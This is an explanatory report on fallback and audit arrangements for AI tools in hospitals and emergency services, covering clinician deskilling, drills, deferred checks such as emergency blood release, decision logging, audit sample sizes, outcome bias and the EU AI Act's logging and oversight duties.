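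A hospital working on paper needs an extra radiologist because each scan takes longer to read. If eight scans arrive in the busiest hour, one radiologist can keep up at five minutes per scan but falls behind at eight minutes.

The duty radiologist should be able to move down a level alone at any hour, but moving up should take two people. A needless move down usually adds some minutes of waiting, while a premature return brings back a known fault. Still, if a stroke alert saves eleven minutes, as the software did in the Houston trial, every patient it would have helped waits eleven minutes longer when it is off. The day of hidden running before a return is therefore reasonable after a failed test but may be too long after a brief provider outage, when a quick run on the stored scans could be enough.

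### Can doctors still do it unaided?

All four levels are based on the assumption that doctors can read scans as well without the AI as they did before it arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. The study compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. In the second period, doctors used it on some days but not on others.

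| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, so something else may have changed. Critics pointed to the workload. The centres recorded 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The last row of the table supports this objection. Trials have generally found that AI raises detection, but here doctors using the AI found fewer adenomas than they had without it three months earlier. Chance could explain that difference. Busier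 clinics or healthier patients would lower both of the later figures, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

Three months also seems too short to forget a skill practised thousands of times. A change of habit is more plausible, such as waiting for the marker instead of searching the whole picture. The new habit would matter as much as a lost skill on the day the AI failed, but it might disappear after a few unaided sessions.

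A convincing replication would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test both groups without it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, it would need at least 820 examinations in each group, and more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Colonoscopy is also unhurried, so the result may not carry over to urgent work such as reading a stroke scan at night. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are already adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

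### What drills can preserve

*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 American emergency medical workers. Nine said that people fall back on their training under stress, though they were talking about difficult calls rather than AI failures. Nine also worried that AI would lead to overreliance and erode skills, especially among less experienced colleagues. One predicted that if a tool lost its connection in the field, nobody would take it out again.

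Hou and colleagues also cite an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high stress. They still carried out the well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. Drills should therefore work well for the fixed parts of a fallback, such as finding the paper forms, labelling blood tubes and phoning results to the right ward. Staff should run some drills at night and without warning, since ECU Health lost two hours reaching the executive on call. Phone calls and handovers need the most practice because stress affects them more.

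Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, argues in Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals are very online* for regular drills in working on paper, because a growing share of clinicians have spent their whole careers with digital records. These clinicians first learn to work on paper during the drills.

Drills do much less to maintain judgement. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year with AI and 50 without it in a drill still does 99 percent of the work with help. Fifty scans are also far too few to reveal a decline like the one in Poland. Regular unaided work would be better, for example one shift in ten with the AI's results hidden until the radiologist has written a report. This adds a little time to each scan, but it still lets the AI check the report and provides enough cases over a year to compare doctors' unaided results with earlier ones. Trainees probably need much more unaided work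 because they are still learning the skill.

A drill also cannot replace people who have left. Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, plans to cut dozens of technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and to rely on monitoring software with built-in AI, according to Soha's *Bệnh viện Mỹ sa thải y tá theo dõi nhịp tim*, a Vietnamese report based on a Futurism article. If that software fails, bedside nurses will have to watch the rhythms in addition to doing their own work. The hospital will have to find out in advance how many patients each nurse can safely watch.

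## Keeping urgent decisions open to later audit

Staff who work on paper, or who have no time to ask a colleague, have to skip some checks, but they can often do them later. *Retrospective review* means checking a decision after staff have acted on it, using records made at the time. It may be too late to help the patient involved, but it can prevent the same mistake with later patients.

### Three checks that hospitals postpone

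Before a transfusion, a laboratory normally tests the patient's blood against the donor's, which can take 45 minutes or more. A patient who is bleeding heavily may die in that time. US rules (FDA, 2021) therefore require a procedure for faster transfusion in life-threatening emergencies. Under section 606.151, a doctor must sign a justification for each of these transfusions. Section 606.160 lets the requesting doctor sign for the release before or after the blood leaves the blood bank.

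*Request for Emergency Release of Blood Products* (2022) is a form on which the doctor declares that waiting for the tests could harm the patient. It also has spaces for the reason, quantity, date and time.

In an emergency transfusion, staff postpone only the slow laboratory tests. The blood bank must still supply correctly labelled blood of a compatible group, usually group O red cells if it doesn't know the patient's group. The laboratory then finishes the tests, and staff can stop the transfusion if the results show a problem while the blood is still running.

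Hospitals also postpone paperwork when a doctor orders a drug aloud during a resuscitation. The nurse repeats the order and the doctor confirms it, which catches a misheard dose in seconds. The doctor checks and signs the written order later.

A third example is "break-glass" access. Hospital software hides some records from staff who aren't treating the patient, but in an emergency a clinician can open one by giving a reason. The software logs the access, and a privacy officer can check afterwards whether it was justified.

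| Practice | Check that waits | Recorded at once | Who reviews | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency release of blood | Compatibility tests | The request, the blood units and the time | The laboratory finishes the tests, and a doctor signs the justification | Tests as soon as possible. The FDA sections give no deadline for the signature. |
| Spoken order | The doctor's check of the written order | The order, the names and the time | The doctor who gave it, or a colleague responsible for the patient | "Promptly" under American hospital rules. Local policy may set a number of hours. |
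| Break-glass access | Permission to see the record | The user, the record, the time and the reason | Usually a privacy officer | American privacy law requires regular reviews of such logs but sets no deadline. |

A signature is weak evidence by itself, because the doctors who sign are vouching for their own decisions. As an outside check, the FDA requires the blood bank or hospital to investigate every reported reaction and to send the agency a written report within seven days of a death. But if an unnecessary emergency release harms nobody, there is no reaction to investigate, and the decision may never be examined unless the hospital also reviews releases that went well.

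### What recorders capture

Aircraft, trains and automated cars record events without anyone having to write them down. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements, including the aircraft's speed, height and control positions. A second recorder keeps the sounds in the cockpit. Investigators could still use Air France 447's recorders to reconstruct the flight second by second after the recorders had spent nearly two years on the seabed.

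A train with ETCS has a *juridical recorder*, which stores evidence for use after an accident. It records messages from the track, brake commands, changes of mode and the driver's confirmations, along with the time and the train's speed and position. An investigator can then tell whether the train was running with reduced protection and whether the driver had acknowledged it.

UN Regulation 157, which also sets the rules for handing control back to the driver, requires a smaller record. The car must record when the automated system switches on or off, when and why it prompts the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre. It must also record driver overrides and severe failures, and the software version must be identifiable. These records show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not what the cameras detected or why the software chose its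 path. In Tempe, investigators could explain the crash only because Uber's software had also stored how it classified the pedestrian from moment to moment.

### A minimum record for an AI-assisted decision

A hospital needs something between these two extremes. This invented record describes an AI stroke alert at night:

| What to record | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Head scan 4471, received at 2:10:00 | Automatic |
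| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, alert threshold 0.60 | Automatic |
| Output and stated confidence | Probable blocked artery, 0.83 | Automatic |
| Times of display and action | Displayed 2:14:10, opened 2:15:02, team called 2:16:40 | Automatic |
| Operating mode and its reason | Advice only, because the scanner is new | Automatic, with a reason from staff |
| The person's choice | Dr Khan accepted the alert and called the team | Automatic |
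| Any skipped check | Second reading postponed, no radiologist free | One tap, with details added later |

The decision latency in this example is 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The computer took 4 minutes and 10 seconds, the alert waited 52 seconds for somebody to open it, and the doctor spent 98 seconds on the review. If the hospital recorded only the time of the call, it could not tell whether to buy a faster computer or add staff.

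The record has to include the AI's output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. The developer may have replaced the model, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. The record also has to show which inputs were available when the decision was made. Otherwise, an auditor might see a blood test that arrived ten minutes later, assume the doctor had it, and think the choice was careless.

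Software should record most of this, since people under pressure misremember times and have more important work than typing. In the earlier expected-loss example, 30 seconds of typing before every decision would add 2.5 units of expected loss, cancelling most of the 3.1-unit reduction from an ideal review. Staff can add their reasons afterwards, as long as the software records when each entry was written, because reasons added after someone learns the outcome deserve less trust.

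### Records that survive the failure

A log can't show what happened during a failure if it stops working along with the system it describes. In December 2024, both flight recorders on a Jeju Air Boeing 737 stopped about four minutes before the plane crashed in South Korea, apparently because it had lost electrical power. A ransomware attack like the one on Hillel Yaffe could similarly disable a hospital's AI logs if they are kept on the network that the attackers lock.

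The AI system should save each output before displaying it, and quickly copy it to a separate store with its own power and passwords. Nobody should be able to edit old entries there. If that store is unavailable, the alert should still appear on the doctor's screen so that a logging failure doesn't delay treatment. The computer should keep the entry locally until the connection returns.

Reviewers also need to see gaps in the record. If entries are numbered consecutively, a jump from 812 to 840 means 27 are missing. A short "still running" message every minute shows when the system stopped, even if it made no decisions that night. Numbered paper forms also make gaps visible after a full shutdown, but someone has to match them with the electronic record later.

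The organisation must also save the record before the software overwrites it. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit recording was lost because the recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and nobody stopped it in time. When someone reports harm, the software should automatically protect the records from the period when the harm occurred.

### How many decisions to review

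If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 decisions without an error, the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. The hospital can't claim that its error rate is zero, but a rate above 1 percent would have produced at least one error in more than 95 percent of such samples. Finding errors raises the bound:

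| Errors in 300 decisions | Share found | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

To show that the error rate is below 0.1 percent, the hospital would need about 3,000 decisions without an error. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they catch only 70 percent, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 1.4 percent.

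Urgent decisions need their own audit sample. Suppose a dispatch centre makes 10,000 AI-assisted decisions a month, of which 200 are urgent. A random audit sample of 300 would include only about six urgent ones. Even if a tenth of all urgent decisions were wrong and every other decision was right, the sample would contain no errors about 55 percent of the time. The centre could correctly report an overall error rate below 1 percent and miss a serious problem in its urgent decisions. Finding no errors in six urgent decisions only rules out urgent error rates above about 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

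The centre would do better to review all 200 urgent decisions. At 15 minutes each, this takes 50 hours a month, and a clean result lowers the bound to about 1.5 percent. If it can't spare that time, reviewing 60 takes 15 hours, and a clean result gives a bound of about 5 percent. It should also review every case in which somebody skipped a check, however well the case turned out.

The sampled decisions should come from different weeks, shifts and staff, because three hundred decisions from one quiet week reveal little about a night when the queue overflows. Each new version of the software needs a new sample.

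These samples could also help estimate the error curve *e(t)* in the expected-loss model. Reviewers can compare the error rates of quick and slow decisions, because the record shows how long each person took. People tend to spend longer on difficult cases, though, so slow decisions may contain more errors even if the extra time helped. A trial that assigns time limits at random would provide stronger evidence.

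### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

People judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in descriptions of real cases. Some reviewers read that the patient suffered a temporary injury, while others read that the same care led to a permanent one. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the description was changed from a temporary injury to a permanent one.

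This bias can also excuse bad decisions. A doctor who accepts an AI's advice without looking at the scan will seem sensible if the patient recovers. Reviewing only cases that ended in harm makes the problem worse, because reviewers don't see the cases where the same rule worked.

Reviewers should first see only the information available at the time, without the AI's advice or the outcome, and write down what they would have done. They can then look at the AI's advice and judge how the person responded to it. They should see the outcome last. The hospital still needs to count reasonable decisions that turned out to be wrong, but it should count them separately from careless ones.

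### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. The list on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sorts emergency patients by urgency.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | The system can automatically record events throughout its life | Which details to record in an emergency system |
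| 14, human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Whether anyone checks each decision before it takes effect |
| 15, robustness | The system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Whether it has a backup |

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises developers to decide what to log based on the system's purpose and risks. The minimum record above is therefore more specific than the law.

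The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate": interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. An emergency system can therefore act before a person reviews the decision, as long as people can still oversee it effectively.

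Article 15 of the EU AI Act permits fallback plans but does not require them. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that a fail-safe plan lets the system safely interrupt its operation when something is wrong. Neither text requires a hospital to have paper forms ready or a second radiologist on call.

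According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove that the organisation meets these duties. It suggests recording the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, and whom the reviewer calls next.

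The organisation must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That is short for retrospective review, because a hospital that samples its decisions once a year could find half the year's logs deleted. By comparison, the FDA requires blood banks to keep records of each product for at least ten years.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

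| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch, patient triage and other uses on the Act's own high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems in use before the first two dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged older system without ever having to meet these requirements.

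The articles also don't apply directly to high-risk AI in most aircraft, cars and trains, which have their own safety laws. *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies only a few of the Act's provisions to these products. The European Union must instead take the AI requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components.

### Harm that a review can't undo

The main objection to postponing a check is that it may come too late to matter, for example after a fatal transfusion. The review can also become a formality, because rejecting a decision after it has been carried out creates work and conflict but seems to change nothing.

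In 2006, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg found evidence of the second problem in the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that let staff bypass the normal limits on patient records. Staff bypassed the limits too often for it to count as an exception. The researchers thought it was not feasible to search the log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the reasons in it were uninformative.

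A hospital can prevent some of this by keeping exceptions rare. If the share of decisions with a skipped check rises from 2 to 10 percent, managers should find out whether there are more emergencies or too few reviewers. They can also test the reviewers by mixing 20 records with known errors into a batch. If the reviewers approve 15 of the 20, their approval of the other records is weak evidence that those records are correct.

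The reviewer should not be the person who made the decision, and needs the power to restore the check or turn the AI off. A late review can still have consequences. Under the EU AI Act, police who use AI to find a suspect's face in recorded footage may in some cases request authorisation up to 48 hours later, according to the European Commission. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it, though officers may still remember what it revealed.

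A medical review can't undo a treatment, so its main value is in protecting later patients, and it has to be quick to do that. If a faulty rule affects six patients a day, a monthly review could come after it has affected 180, compared with about six for a review the next morning. The deadline should therefore depend on how quickly an error can spread. A fault in software that 50 hospitals share needs a much faster review than one doctor's unusual choice.
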